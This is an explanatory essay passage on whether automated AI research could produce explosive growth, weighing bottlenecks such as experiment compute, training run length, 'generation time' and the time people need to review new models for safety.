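Faster thinking speeds up a project proportionally only if thinking takes up all of the project's time. If a project repeats a cycle of one day of thinking, four days of experiments and two days of human review, a researcher who thinks 50 times as fast completes each cycle in just over six days instead of seven.

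Fifty normal copies could test fifty ideas in each cycle, if there were enough machines to run all the experiments. The fast researcher could do the same, since it could plan fifty experiments in a day. So when experiments take most of the time, having a faster researcher is worth about as much as having more researchers.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* cautions that models driven by cognitive labour alone exaggerate the case for runaway progress if experiments keep needing as much computation as before. It is uncertain how far labour can replace experiments, and Tadepalli cites estimates ranging from no substitution to easy substitution. Researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* thought that with a tenth of the computation they would work only 40% more slowly, which suggests that a clever team can manage with smaller experiments.

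Optimists also expect automation to remove some of the bottlenecks. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate automating all software research and 5% of research in other sectors, and growth becomes explosive within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. That condition is demanding, but the finding means that a list of today's slow stages doesn't by itself rule out a large acceleration.

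Ord shows why the duration of each stage matters. He uses "generation time" to mean the time taken by one trip around the feedback loop. If it stays at three months, there are four generations a year, however much each one improves on the last. Progress can still be extremely fast, but it can approach infinity at a finite date, as many growth models predict it will, only if the generations rapidly become shorter. If the first took three months and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into six months. Real generations would stop shrinking at some point, and Ord expects that faster-than-exponential growth would probably end there.

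Training each new model takes a minimum number of sequential steps, which extra copies can't reduce. Davidson and Houlden tested the effect of retraining by assuming that developers would use some of their software improvements to shorten training runs, and their results hardly changed. But this test relies on better software continuing to reduce the duration of training as well as its total computation. Once a run is close to its minimum number of steps, further reductions in computation would free chips but wouldn't produce the next model much sooner.

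Human review can set a similar minimum. Davidson and Houlden assume that nobody pauses to understand new developments, check that a system is safe or assess legal risks. If people took two weeks to approve each new model, there could be at most 26 generations a year, whatever the speed or number of the AI researchers. Review also limits how many results a company can use. If 1,000 copies each produce one result a day and ten people can each check 20, then 800 results a day go unchecked, and faster copies would only add to the backlog.

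More reviewers can clear the queue, but they can't check a single difficult result much faster than one person could. AI systems could do part of the checking, and a computer can do nearly all of it for proofs and some programs. There is no such automatic check for whether a new model is safe to use, so its developer has to choose between waiting for people to judge it and trusting other AI systems to do so.
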